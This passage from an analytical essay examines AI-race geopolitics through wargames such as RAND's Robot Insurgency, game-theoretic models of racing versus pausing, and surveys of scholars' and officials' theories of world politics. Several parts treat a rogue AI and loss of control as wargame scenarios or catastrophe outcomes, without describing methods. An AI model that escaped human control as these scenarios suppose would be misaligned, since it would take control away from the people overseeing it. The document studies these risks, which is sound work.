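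These officials debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They concluded that they needed international cooperation but that negotiations were too slow during a crisis. They therefore wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly, which is an institutionalist argument for standing rules.

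The Americans in Robot Insurgency all wanted China's help against the AI, but they might have been as cautious about rivals as the Europeans were if they had faced the FlowGPT crisis. The attackers in that crisis were criminals. A potential adversary might be sheltering them, or might learn from shared intelligence how to carry out the same attacks. No government could shelter the rogue AI in Robot Insurgency or expect to benefit from it.

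### When someone plays the rival

Designers can use an AI agent as the rival instead of recruiting another team. In *Red Kraken*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington held in July 2026, members of Congress played the American side and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played China. The agent targeted the contractors that supply American forces. When the Americans kept trying to defend a wide range of targets, it attacked undefended software that planned shipments, to give commanders false information.

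A human team could then see its opponent adapt, which is impossible in RAND's format. But the designers chose the doctrine and the task, so the agent's hostility is part of the exercise's rules and is not evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave. CNAS also has a Gaming Lab, but Stokes's study of AGI is an analysis without players.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game designed by academics, people play the governments and technology companies competing to develop AI, so each team has to deal with the others' decisions. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), the game's designers draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. The designers report that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard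 to align with their governments'. States that had fallen behind often started conflicts near the end of the game.

A defensive realist would attribute such conflicts to fear of the rival, as in RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing. But the players also know that the game is about to end, which could cause conflicts late in the game whatever they believe about states.

An invented example shows how a known final turn can make attacking worthwhile. Suppose a government that is falling behind gets 2 points for every turn of peace, while attacking gets it 5 points once and nothing afterwards. With r turns left, peace yields 2r points, so attacking is better only if 2r is less than 5, which means in the last two turns. Now suppose nobody knows when the game will end, and after each turn there is a 90 per cent chance of another. The expected number of turns left, counting the present one, is 1 / (1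 − 0.9) = 10. Peace then yields an expected 20 points, so attacking is never better.

The losing side starts the conflicts, but it may do so either because it fears its rival or because the session is about to end and it has nothing left to lose. Designers could test this by ending the game at a random time. If states that had fallen behind still attacked as often, fear of the rival would be the better explanation.

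The fixed ending may seem realistic to players who think the first superintelligence will decide the contest for good, since governments would then face a last turn too. A designer who stops the game when one side reaches superintelligence builds that belief into the rules, and players who think a laggard could recover have no chance to show it.

### The exercises behind AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project used exercises as material for its stories, first for *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, and again for *AI 2040*.

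The exercises are useful to the writers but weak as evidence for readers. A player may do something the writers had not considered, such as offering a treaty at an awkward moment, and the writers can ask whether a real government would do it. The writers also choose which moments to use. If 20 groups race and five negotiate, a story can include either outcome, and someone who reads only the story cannot tell how often each occurred. Exercises contributed to a forecast in which the American president refuses a treaty and to a recommendation in which the president proposes one, so they did not dictate either plot.

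The exercises also risk being circular. Designers who expect governments to race may write an opening that makes racing look sensible, watch players race, and become more confident in their forecast. Outside players reduce this risk because they can reject the designers' expectations, but only if the rules give them a realistic way to do so.

### Do different professions choose differently?

Robot Insurgency offers the best available comparison of professions, because Smith and colleagues counted how many current and former officials and how many analysts played in each run. Principals are people who have held senior government posts.

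| Run | Government principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Eleven of the 12 players in the third run were analysts, and all 11 players in the fourth had worked in government. Both groups wanted to attack the rogue AI and to get China's cooperation against it. If officials were much more inclined than analysts to treat China as an enemy regardless of the facts, the fourth run should have gone differently.

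The comparison is still weak. It depends on one run of each kind, and the danger in the second turn was so widely shared that almost anyone might have recommended cooperation. The analysts also specialised in AI policy and national security, so they may have thought more like officials than machine-learning researchers would. Finally, the reports focus on themes that recur across runs, but an idea raised in every run may have had overwhelming support in one and only a couple of advocates in another.

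The runs differed in some ways. Players in two of them discussed how the public would react. Some suggested asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed. Smith and colleagues do not say which two runs these were, so readers cannot match the difference to the players' professions.

There is better evidence that the situation matters. In Robot Insurgency, the same people in the same roles first weighed a military response to China and then sought its help. Only their knowledge of the attacker had changed, so their professions cannot explain the shift. Two Moonshots used the same format and also cast players as the president's advisers, but its players split over whether to counter China or seek an entente, because the briefing described both a rival's crash programme and a possible danger to humanity.

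Comparing RAND's exercises with Intelligence Rising does not help show whether players' professions or the games' rules explain their behavior, because both differ. RAND's players advise one government for two turns, while players of Intelligence Rising compete with one another until the game ends. If conflicts are more common in the academics' game, the cause could be the players themselves, the live opponents or playing to a final turn.

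### An experiment that could separate profession from rules

A useful experiment would run the same crisis with some groups made up entirely of national security officials and others entirely of AI researchers. Every session would use the same briefing, options and facilitator's script. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible for exploring a crisis but makes the runs harder to compare.

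An experiment could randomly assign half the groups in each profession to one set of rules and half to another. For example, half could advise the United States while a briefing described China's actions, and half could face a live team playing China. If officials chose confrontation more often than researchers under both sets of rules, profession would be a plausible cause. If both professions chose confrontation more often with the briefing than against the live team, the rules would be a plausible cause.

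Each player should privately write down a recommendation, with reasons, after the briefing and before any discussion. Otherwise one persuasive player, such as a former general, could sway the whole table. Coders who did not know the players' professions would then apply the six questions to these reasons. Players should also write down how likely they think it is that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and that people would lose control of AGI. Two Moonshots suggests that these beliefs would influence their recommendations, and AI researchers' beliefs may well differ from officials'.

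The private answers would also make the experiment much cheaper. Suppose that 70 per cent of officials and 40 per cent of researchers would recommend an offer to China. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the organisers would need this many independent answers from each profession:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.7 − 0.4)² ≈ 39

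A study that counted only each group's final recommendation would need about 80 sessions, or about 960 people at 12 to a table, if groups differed as much as individuals. If it counted each person's private answer instead, 80 people in about seven sessions would be enough. RAND held 52 sessions in a year, so an organisation of its size could run even the larger version. Testing whether the rules affect one profession more than the other would take about four times as many people, for a difference of the same size.

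The organisers can assign rules at random but not professions. Officials may be older or more senior than AI researchers, or more used to speaking in meetings, and any of these differences could affect their advice. In Robot Insurgency, the run with the highest share of analysts also had the most junior players. The organisers should therefore match the groups by seniority as far as they can.

Organisers should also vary who plays each post. Some of RAND's former officials played posts they knew from experience, and the facilitator asked everyone to represent the interests of their assigned post. A researcher playing the secretary of defence might argue for military options because the post calls for it. If each profession filled every post equally often, the organisers could compare officials and researchers in the same post.

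## Do beliefs about the technology matter more than theories of states?

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead favoured more aggressive responses to China. Beliefs about AI may shape written scenarios in a similar way. Two writers who agree about how states behave could still write opposite scenarios if only one of them expects AI to be decisive and controllable. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that AI's influence on geopolitics "will depend on the technology's trajectory". If beliefs about the technology explain most of the difference between scenarios, labels such as realist and institutionalist may partly reflect disagreements about AI.

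A small game shows how far this explanation can go. It keeps the governments' goals fixed and varies only the danger of the technology.

### One game with three outcomes

In this example with invented payoffs, two governments each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, and each cares only about its own payoff. If both hold back, each gets 6 and there is no risk of catastrophe. If only one races and nothing goes wrong, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 5. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, gives both 0. Its probability is q if one government races and r if both do.

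A government can therefore expect these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 2(1 − q) |
| Race | 10(1 − q) | 5(1 − r) |

The best choice depends on q and r:

| Danger | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1, r = 0.2 | Racing gives 9, holding back 6 | Racing gives 4, holding back 1.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| q = 0.5, r = 0.6 | Racing gives 5, holding back 6 | Racing gives 2, holding back 1 | Stag hunt |
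| q = 0.5, r = 0.9 | Racing gives 5, holding back 6 | Racing gives 0.5, holding back 1 | Both hold back |

When the danger is low, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both governments race and get 4 each instead of the 6 each they would get if neither raced. When the danger is moderate, each does best by copying the other. When the danger is high, a second racer makes catastrophe so likely that a government would rather fall behind than join the race.

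If 6 > 10(1 − q), which means q is above 0.4, holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back. If r > 0.6 + 0.4q, it is also the best reply to a rival that races. When q is 0.5, for example, r must be above 0.8.

A coder who read these outcomes as three stories might label the first realist and the last institutionalist, although the governments' motives never change.

The 40 per cent threshold is high because the game treats catastrophe as only slightly worse than being left behind. If catastrophe scored −30 instead of 0, the threshold would be 4/40, or 10 per cent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a similar game. In that game, governments can agree to pause once the probability of catastrophe passes 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

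The essay also points out that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. Likewise, the derivation above does not use the payoff of 2 for being left behind. This is surprising, since writers who favour racing often stress how terrible a rival's victory would be. But the worse it is to lose, the more a government must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the danger is at the middle level and a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back gives it 6p + (1 − p) and racing gives it 5p + 2(1 − p), so it should hold back if p is above one half. If being left behind were worth 0 instead of 2, p would have to be above two-thirds.

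### RAND's models of the race

In a more general model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also keep the two countries self-interested. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

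(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, this is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. A shared cost below that, such as 1, produces a prisoner's dilemma, and one above it, such as 3, produces a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In their model, a country never does best by holding back when its rival races, because they assume a second racer adds no further danger. They acknowledge that relaxing this assumption would change the game.

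Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. Institutionalists expect repeated dealings to make cooperation easier, but this game ends when AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 1, each country sticks to one pace, and caution earns a country 0.2 more than accelerating would in every round without AGI. Under Abraham and colleagues' formula, cooperation can then be stable only if AGI has less than a 12.5 per cent chance of arriving in each round. An institutionalist who expects AGI in 20 years and one who expects it in two could therefore disagree about whether a treaty would last, even if they agree about how states behave.

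Root, in another RAND paper, is more pessimistic about repeated play. He starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but each sabotages the other. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology. In both RAND papers, though, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation rational.

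### Why defensive realists might cooperate

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner does in *Situational Awareness*, and that states behave as defensive realists expect. They say that they do not argue for either premise, so their defensive realism is an explicit geopolitical prior.

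Their first objection to racing is that it could start a war, because a rival might attack the leader's data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues also warn. The leader can avoid this only if the rival does not understand what is at stake, cannot see how far the project has got, or thinks it can win. If the rival does not understand the stakes, there is little reason to race against it. Secrecy is unlikely because the project would need so much electricity, equipment and staff. And if the race is close enough for the rival to expect victory, the leader has no time to spare for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because the leader loses its lead if spies can steal its research, and its rival may attack if they cannot.

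Katzke and Futerman also object that developers racing to build a powerful AI could lose control of it. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so an AI would have to improve very suddenly to give one country a decisive advantage. Sudden improvement would also leave researchers the least time to develop new safety methods. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their domestic opponents as easily as foreign ones, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

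Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. On the reading that fits their text, their example gives each government 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, so a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect. The game above required a chance of one in two at the middle level of danger, so their argument depends heavily on how much worse a race is than restraint.

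Another of their examples shows why trust still matters. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will race even though it knows racing threatens humanity. An agreement would change its mind only by reducing the chance that China builds superintelligence to less than 10 per cent.

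Whether an agreement could do that depends on what inspectors would see. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that states can control a technology most easily when its military and civilian uses look different and when it is not yet integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can then check for the forbidden use without learning many other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think AI in general meets neither condition but a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would depend on it yet.

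Verification is the weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's case. The companies trying to build superintelligence also sell their models to millions of customers, and a large training run could serve either purpose. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed less computing power.

A single coder would label *The Manhattan Trap* defensive realist, with institutionalist as the secondary label because the agreement it proposes depends on verification. Aschenbrenner also expects a decisive advantage but recommends winning, partly because he worries less about control. Expecting a decisive advantage is therefore not enough to predict an author's advice. This pattern may be common, since Amadori and colleagues found that experts who expect dominance and those who expect extinction largely agree about how fast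 AI will advance but disagree about whether people can control it.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Critics replied that any country that paused would give its rivals the advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this reply with a model of two selfish states. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the institute.

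Each state chooses either to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and make its AI completely safe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be larger than 1. The other variables are the gap between the two states' abilities and the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires.

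For two evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything and little uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

The lower threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage shrinks by 30 per cent. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect, because a state that is less sure what it takes to win gains less by cutting corners.

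Unequal states can choose different policies. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both chose the same policy. When catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader has little reason to take risks because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it does.

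*AI 2027* reverses this: China asks for limits while it is behind, and the White House refuses them. The scenario and the model differ in their assumptions about how a pause would affect the leader's advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that pauses along with its rival is still likely to win later, whereas American officials in *AI 2027* see a treaty as giving up their lead. A treaty that froze the two countries' relative positions might therefore appeal to Washington, but it would give Beijing much less reason to sign.

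Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, which makes a pause more likely. They cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence is weak, because a government gives up little by signing a declaration, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's view of the contest: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The model explains what governments would do if they feared catastrophe enough, but Roussel and colleagues have not shown that the leading governments do fear it that much.

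### When one factor settles everything

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by the team that sorted experts into the doctrines of dominance, extinction and replacement, goes furthest in letting the technology determine events. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, the team expects the leader to pull further ahead once AI does most AI research. How good a country's AI is at AI research then determines its military strength and everything else that matters strategically.

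The superpowers race, and the race ends in one of three ways. One country dominates the world permanently, a country that is falling behind starts a major war, or people lose control of the AI. Other countries can do little except ally with a superpower and hope, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". It works only if that superpower wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war and then chooses to respect its allies' independence.

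The paper reaches these outcomes by explicitly assuming that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development. This assumption rules out the institutionalist's answer before the analysis begins, so the race that follows is not evidence that governments cannot cooperate. In a later paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, the same team proposes a binding agreement among middle powers that could begin without the superpowers' help. The team could move from forecasting a race to recommending a treaty without changing its beliefs about AI.

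The effect of visible AI progress also depends on whether governments can make agreements. Katzke and Futerman welcome visibility because it would help each government check that the other is keeping a treaty. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, where there is no treaty, visible progress lets the laggard see that it has one last chance to attack.

### Power through slow diffusion

All of these papers allow that AI could arrive suddenly and change the balance of power. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, instead compare AI with electricity. They call both general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on progress in related fields. They argue that such technologies affect military power broadly and slowly, and give the most help to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

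Engineers developed the electric dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884, but armed forces took decades to make full use of electricity. It eventually gave them radio, searchlights, better submarines and more accurate guns. Factories were slow to benefit too, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came only after owners reorganised their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

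Being first with one application was not enough. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak to exploit the lead. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

This view would change the payoffs in the first game. If racing alone were worth 7 instead of 10, because other countries had time to adapt, both governments could hold back once the danger of catastrophe exceeded 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. Katzke and Futerman cite Ding and Dafoe on a similar point, and accept that gradual diffusion would probably prevent any country from gaining a decisive advantage. Stokes, in a report for CNAS, likewise expects countries to have trouble converting AGI into power.

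Even with slow diffusion, a country with a strong industrial base could end up far ahead, and Ding and Dafoe reject the idea that laggards automatically catch up. Realists would still expect the leading country's rivals to worry, but those rivals would have years to arm, find allies or build their own industries, so ordinary balancing is more likely than a desperate attack.

The comparison with electricity has an important weakness because AI, unlike electricity, may be able to do research that improves the technology itself. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI may already have begun to speed up its own development, since coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. Ding and Dafoe wrote before such agents existed. Still, sceptics such as Paul Scharre point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. AI could therefore advance very quickly in the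 laboratory but much more slowly in the armed forces.

Nuclear weapons may also limit what a leader in AI can do. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government might still strike early in a crisis if it wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail. Mistaken beliefs about AI can therefore still affect what governments do.

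### Relative gains, trust and commitments

The first game leaves out relative gains, an omission Grieco also criticized in the usual prisoner's dilemma. To include them, suppose each government subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. Each government then gains less when both hold back, because its rival benefits too. The table shows how likely catastrophe must be if only one government races for holding back to be the best reply to a rival that holds back.

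| Fraction of the rival's payoff subtracted | Needed probability if catastrophe is worth 0 | Needed probability if catastrophe is worth −30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% |

At the middle level of danger, where q is 0.5, governments that subtract more than a fifth of their rival's payoff are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Only the theory of states has changed, so beliefs about AI cannot explain everything, although a large enough danger can outweigh a strong concern for relative gains. The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence of which matters more to real governments. The method also fails for a government that subtracts all of its rival's payoff. Such a government would count the destruction of both countries as a draw, which no realist who thinks states want to survive would accept.

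When governments face a stag hunt, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so. Defensive realists would call this a security dilemma, while constructivists would put more weight on how the two countries already see each other.

Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one thinks q is 0.1 and r is 0.2, while the other thinks q is 0.5 and r is 0.6. The first will race whatever its rival does, and the second, if it expects this, will race too, even though it would prefer that both hold back. Inspectors could not solve this problem, because the first government would want to race even against a rival it trusted completely, unless it changed its mind about the technology. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem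 by assuming that both countries assess the risks the same way, and they suggest differing perceptions as a subject for later work.

Commitments could become harder to keep if a pause succeeds. Suppose two governments stop at the middle level of danger and their researchers use the time to make AI safer, reducing q from 0.5 to 0.3. Racing alone is now worth 7, more than the 6 that each gets from holding back, so both have a reason to break the agreement. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect, in a version of their model that unfolds over time, that a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead.

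Katzke and Futerman think an agreement would need little enforcement because neither side would want to break it, but that is true only while racing remains dangerous enough. Institutionalists would want the two governments to agree in advance on how they will develop the safer technology together. Realists would want each to keep some means of stopping the other, such as the exposed data centres in *AI 2040*. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might enable countries to make binding commitments. That could weaken anarchy between them, much as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*.

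## Does profession predict views of world politics in general?

Two governments that care enough about relative gains can end up racing even when both fear a catastrophe, so a writer's beliefs about what states want can change how a scenario ends. A writer might pick up those beliefs at work. A defence official may spend years planning for what a rival could do in a war, while a machine-learning researcher may be used to sharing results with colleagues in other countries.

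Surveys of scholars, officials and the public give only limited support to the idea that profession predicts views of world politics. The clearest finding is a link between the theories scholars favor and their political views, not their jobs, and officials believe a mixture of theories. None of the surveys sampled AI researchers or effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The surveys can therefore suggest how large differences between groups tend to be, but not which way AI researchers lean.

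### Scholars' politics and their theories

International relations scholars disagree so much about theory that their profession is an imprecise guide to what any one of them believes. In a 2009 survey by TRIP, the project that also coded journal articles, 63 per cent of scholars named a school of thought. About 18 per cent of all respondents chose realism, 17 per cent constructivism and 16 per cent liberalism, which includes institutionalism.

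In *Politics and Paradigm Preferences* (2012), Rathbun used this survey to test whether scholars' politics predict their theories. The survey had 2,724 respondents in ten countries, 62 per cent of them in the United States, and a response rate of 46 per cent. Scholars placed themselves on a scale from 1 (very liberal or left-wing) to 7 (very conservative or right-wing). Rathbun counted scholars as institutionalists if they chose liberalism as their school of thought and described their work as rationalist, meaning that it treats states as calculating actors.

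| Group | Scholars | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Realists influenced by Morgenthau | 25 | 4.32 |
| Realists influenced by Mearsheimer | 27 | 4.00 |
| Realists influenced by Waltz | 47 | 3.68 |
| All realists | 384 | 3.49 |
| No paradigm | 344 | 2.73 |
| Institutionalists | 215 | 2.68 |
| Constructivists | 361 | 2.46 |
| Marxists | 94 | 1.61 |

Liberals of all kinds averaged 2.57, so realists were on average 0.92 points to their right, or about 0.7 of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen realist would be further right than a randomly chosen liberal about 69 per cent of the time. The difference is real, but half of the realists were left of centre, and a coder who guessed a scholar's theory from their score would often be wrong.

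Rathbun also estimated that a scholar's chance of being a realist rose from 7 per cent on the far left to 27 per cent in the middle and 59 per cent on the far right. The chance of being a constructivist fell from 22 to 7 per cent, while the chance of being an institutionalist stayed between 5 and 10 per cent. Politics therefore helps to predict who is a realist but is little help in predicting who is an institutionalist. Only 11 per cent of scholars were right of centre, so few were near the far right.

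Rathbun found that realists were still 0.73 points to the right of scholars with no paradigm after controlling for research subject, academic rank, gender and views about method. Research subject could have explained the link, because years of reading about wars could make people both more conservative and more realist, and scholars of international security were further right than others.

He suggests a psychological explanation instead. Structural realists emphasise fear, and psychologists have found that people who see the world as dangerous tend to be more conservative. Older realists emphasise greed and competition, which resembles the view of life as a "competitive jungle" found among people who favour hierarchy. The explanation is plausible but untested here, because TRIP measured scholars' politics but not these traits.

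Offensive and defensive realists may not differ in their politics. The scholars influenced by Mearsheimer were 0.32 points to the right of those influenced by Waltz, but the groups were so small that chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

The link between scholars' political views and their paradigm was weaker among positivists, who want to study politics as objectively as natural scientists study nature. Realists were 0.62 points to the right of scholars with no paradigm among positivists, and 1.16 points to the right among scholars who called themselves neither positivists nor post-positivists. Rathbun infers that a commitment to objectivity helps scholars keep their political views out of their theories. But scholars whose political views matter less to their research may also be more likely to choose positivism.

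Nationality also matters. In Britain, liberals were to the right of realists, the reverse of the American pattern. The only explanation Rathbun suggests is that "liberalism" means different things in the two countries. A survey of AI researchers in London and San Francisco could have the same problem if it asked them to choose a label.

Most AI researchers do not identify with a school of international relations theory. According to Oakes, Peterson and Tierney, American scholars teach their students that the main schools define the field. People who never took the course have no reason to think of themselves as institutionalists, though they may still hold institutionalist beliefs. *The Myth of the Eclectic IR Scholar* (2023) analysed the beliefs of nearly 2,000 scholars and found that those who reject the labels do not differ much from those who accept them. The divide between realists and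 institutionalists was the second main dimension on which scholars differed. Researchers could therefore ask AI specialists whether rivals will keep agreements, and why, without using the labels.

### From theory to policy

A scholar's theory only modestly predicts the policies the scholar supports. Farley's *On Paradigms Mattering* reports that in a later TRIP survey of American scholars, 30 per cent of realists favoured using force if Iran acquired a nuclear weapon, compared with 19 per cent of liberals and 18 per cent of constructivists. Large majorities in every school opposed it. The survey's organisers noted in The American Prospect that realists were the most likely to favour intervention in Iran but not in other countries.

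Profession is only weakly linked to policy advice through theory, because the links from profession to theory and from theory to advice are both modest. Suppose that half of one profession and a fifth of another are realists, that everyone else is a liberal, and that realists and liberals in both professions answer the Iran question as the realist and liberal scholars did. Support for force would be 24.5 per cent in the first profession and 21.2 per cent in the second. A difference of 30 percentage points in the share of realists would therefore produce a difference of only about 3 points in support for force. Profession could also affect advice in other ways, such as through knowledge of what an air strike can achieve.

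### What officials know and believe

National security officials have a reputation for realism, but survey evidence only partly bears it out. Avey and Desch (2013), in *2011 Policymaker Survey*, tried to contact 915 people who had held senior posts under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, and 234 of them completed the questionnaire. The posts were in the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and similar bodies. Avey and Desch asked whether the officials had heard of six theories, and put further questions to those who had. Four of the theories bear on how states or other large groups behave:

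| Theory | Had heard of it | At least somewhat confident in it | Said it influenced their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured destruction: secure nuclear forces on both sides make conflict less likely | 99% | 86% | 56% |
| Waltz's realism: the distribution of power matters more than domestic politics | 69% | 52% | 54% |
| Democratic peace: democracies are unlikely to fight each other | 56% | 63% | 47% |
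| Clash of civilizations: civilizations will matter more than states | 90% | 37% | 32% |

The last two columns cover only officials who had heard of the theory. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all officials who knew a theory and had some confidence in it. By this measure, officials were no more committed to Waltz's realism (about 36 per cent) than to one of its main competitors, the liberal theory of the democratic peace (about 35 per cent).

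They were much surer about nuclear deterrence, but an official can believe in deterrence without accepting the rest of realism. *When the World's at Stake*, the survey team's article in War on the Rocks, argued that policymakers want "mid-range theories", which explain one class of events, such as crises between nuclear powers. An official who wrote an AI scenario might therefore draw on firm beliefs about deterrence but no general theory of how states behave.

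The figures are not comparable with those for scholars, because scholars chose one school, whereas officials rated each theory separately and could have confidence in several. The officials' list also left out institutionalism, so the survey cannot show whether they expect monitored agreements to last. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser often described as a realist, signed the survey invitation. His name probably raised the response rate, but it may have appealed most to officials who shared his outlook.

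Security officials also differ in their training. Among the respondents, 30 per cent had trained mainly in international affairs, 15 per cent in political science, 11 per cent in history and 9 per cent in law. Only 3 per cent, about seven people, had trained in the natural or computer sciences. Officials also learn some theory at work. Of those familiar with Waltz's realism, 47 per cent had read his main book and 54 per cent had heard about it from colleagues.

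Later surveys covered a wider range of officials. TRIP's *Policymaker Surveys* describes one from 2017 and 2018 that drew 625 responses from people working on security, trade and development. This mix could help researchers compare officials with the same employer but different jobs. In the next round, only 291 of 3,579 officials (about 8 per cent) responded, according to TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2022*, compared with about 41 per cent of scholars in the 2014 survey described in TRIP's *Faculty Surveys*. Officials who respond may be unusually interested in academic theories.

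### Elites and the public

The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that the American public is more realist than scholars usually suppose, and that elites are more liberal internationalist than the public, meaning that they put more faith in cooperation and international institutions. If he is right, working in foreign policy does not seem to make people realists, and might make them less realist.

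But Good Authority's *Is the American Public Realist* pointed out that the best-informed citizens may share the elites' views. The gap would then come from political knowledge, which people can acquire without working in government. The essay also suggested that the public's realist beliefs may not be very stable, since people could adopt internationalist beliefs instead as they hear more about politics.

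Kertzer and McGraw (2012), in *Folk Realism*, tested realism's assumptions on ordinary citizens. Joshua Kertzer has since compared elites and the public using dozens of experiments run on both groups and decades of American foreign policy surveys. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently elites make decisions, and he traced many of the gaps in attitudes to basic differences in who belongs to each group, not to expertise.

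Age and sex can also distort comparisons between professions. The officials in Avey and Desch's survey were 59 years old on average, and 85 per cent were men. In Rathbun's data, men were 0.38 points to the right of women after he controlled for theory and rank. If a survey found officials more realist than a younger group of AI researchers, the difference could be due to age. Most of the officials Avey and Desch surveyed grew up during the Cold War, which may also help explain their confidence in nuclear deterrence.

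### Does a forecaster's theory predict accuracy?

If officials and AI researchers did hold different theories, readers might want to know whose forecasts to trust. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of expert political forecasting. He collected forecasts from 284 experts, mostly about the next one to five years, and compared the experts by background and outlook, including whether they were left or right, realist or institutionalist, and optimist or pessimist.

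None of these outlooks was a good guide to accuracy, according to SoBrief's summary of *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins's review of the book explains that years of experience and working on one's own subject didn't separate the better forecasters from the worse either. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* adds that qualifications and access to classified information made no difference. Accuracy depended on how experts reasoned, and the less accurate group tended to apply a single analytical tool to many different subjects.

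These results give readers little reason to prefer a realist's AI scenario to an institutionalist's, and somewhat more reason to be wary of a scenario that explains every government's decisions with the same theory. But Tetlock's experts were forecasting fairly ordinary political events. A theory that made little difference to their accuracy could matter more if AI changed the balance of power within months.

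### Training, career choice and hiring

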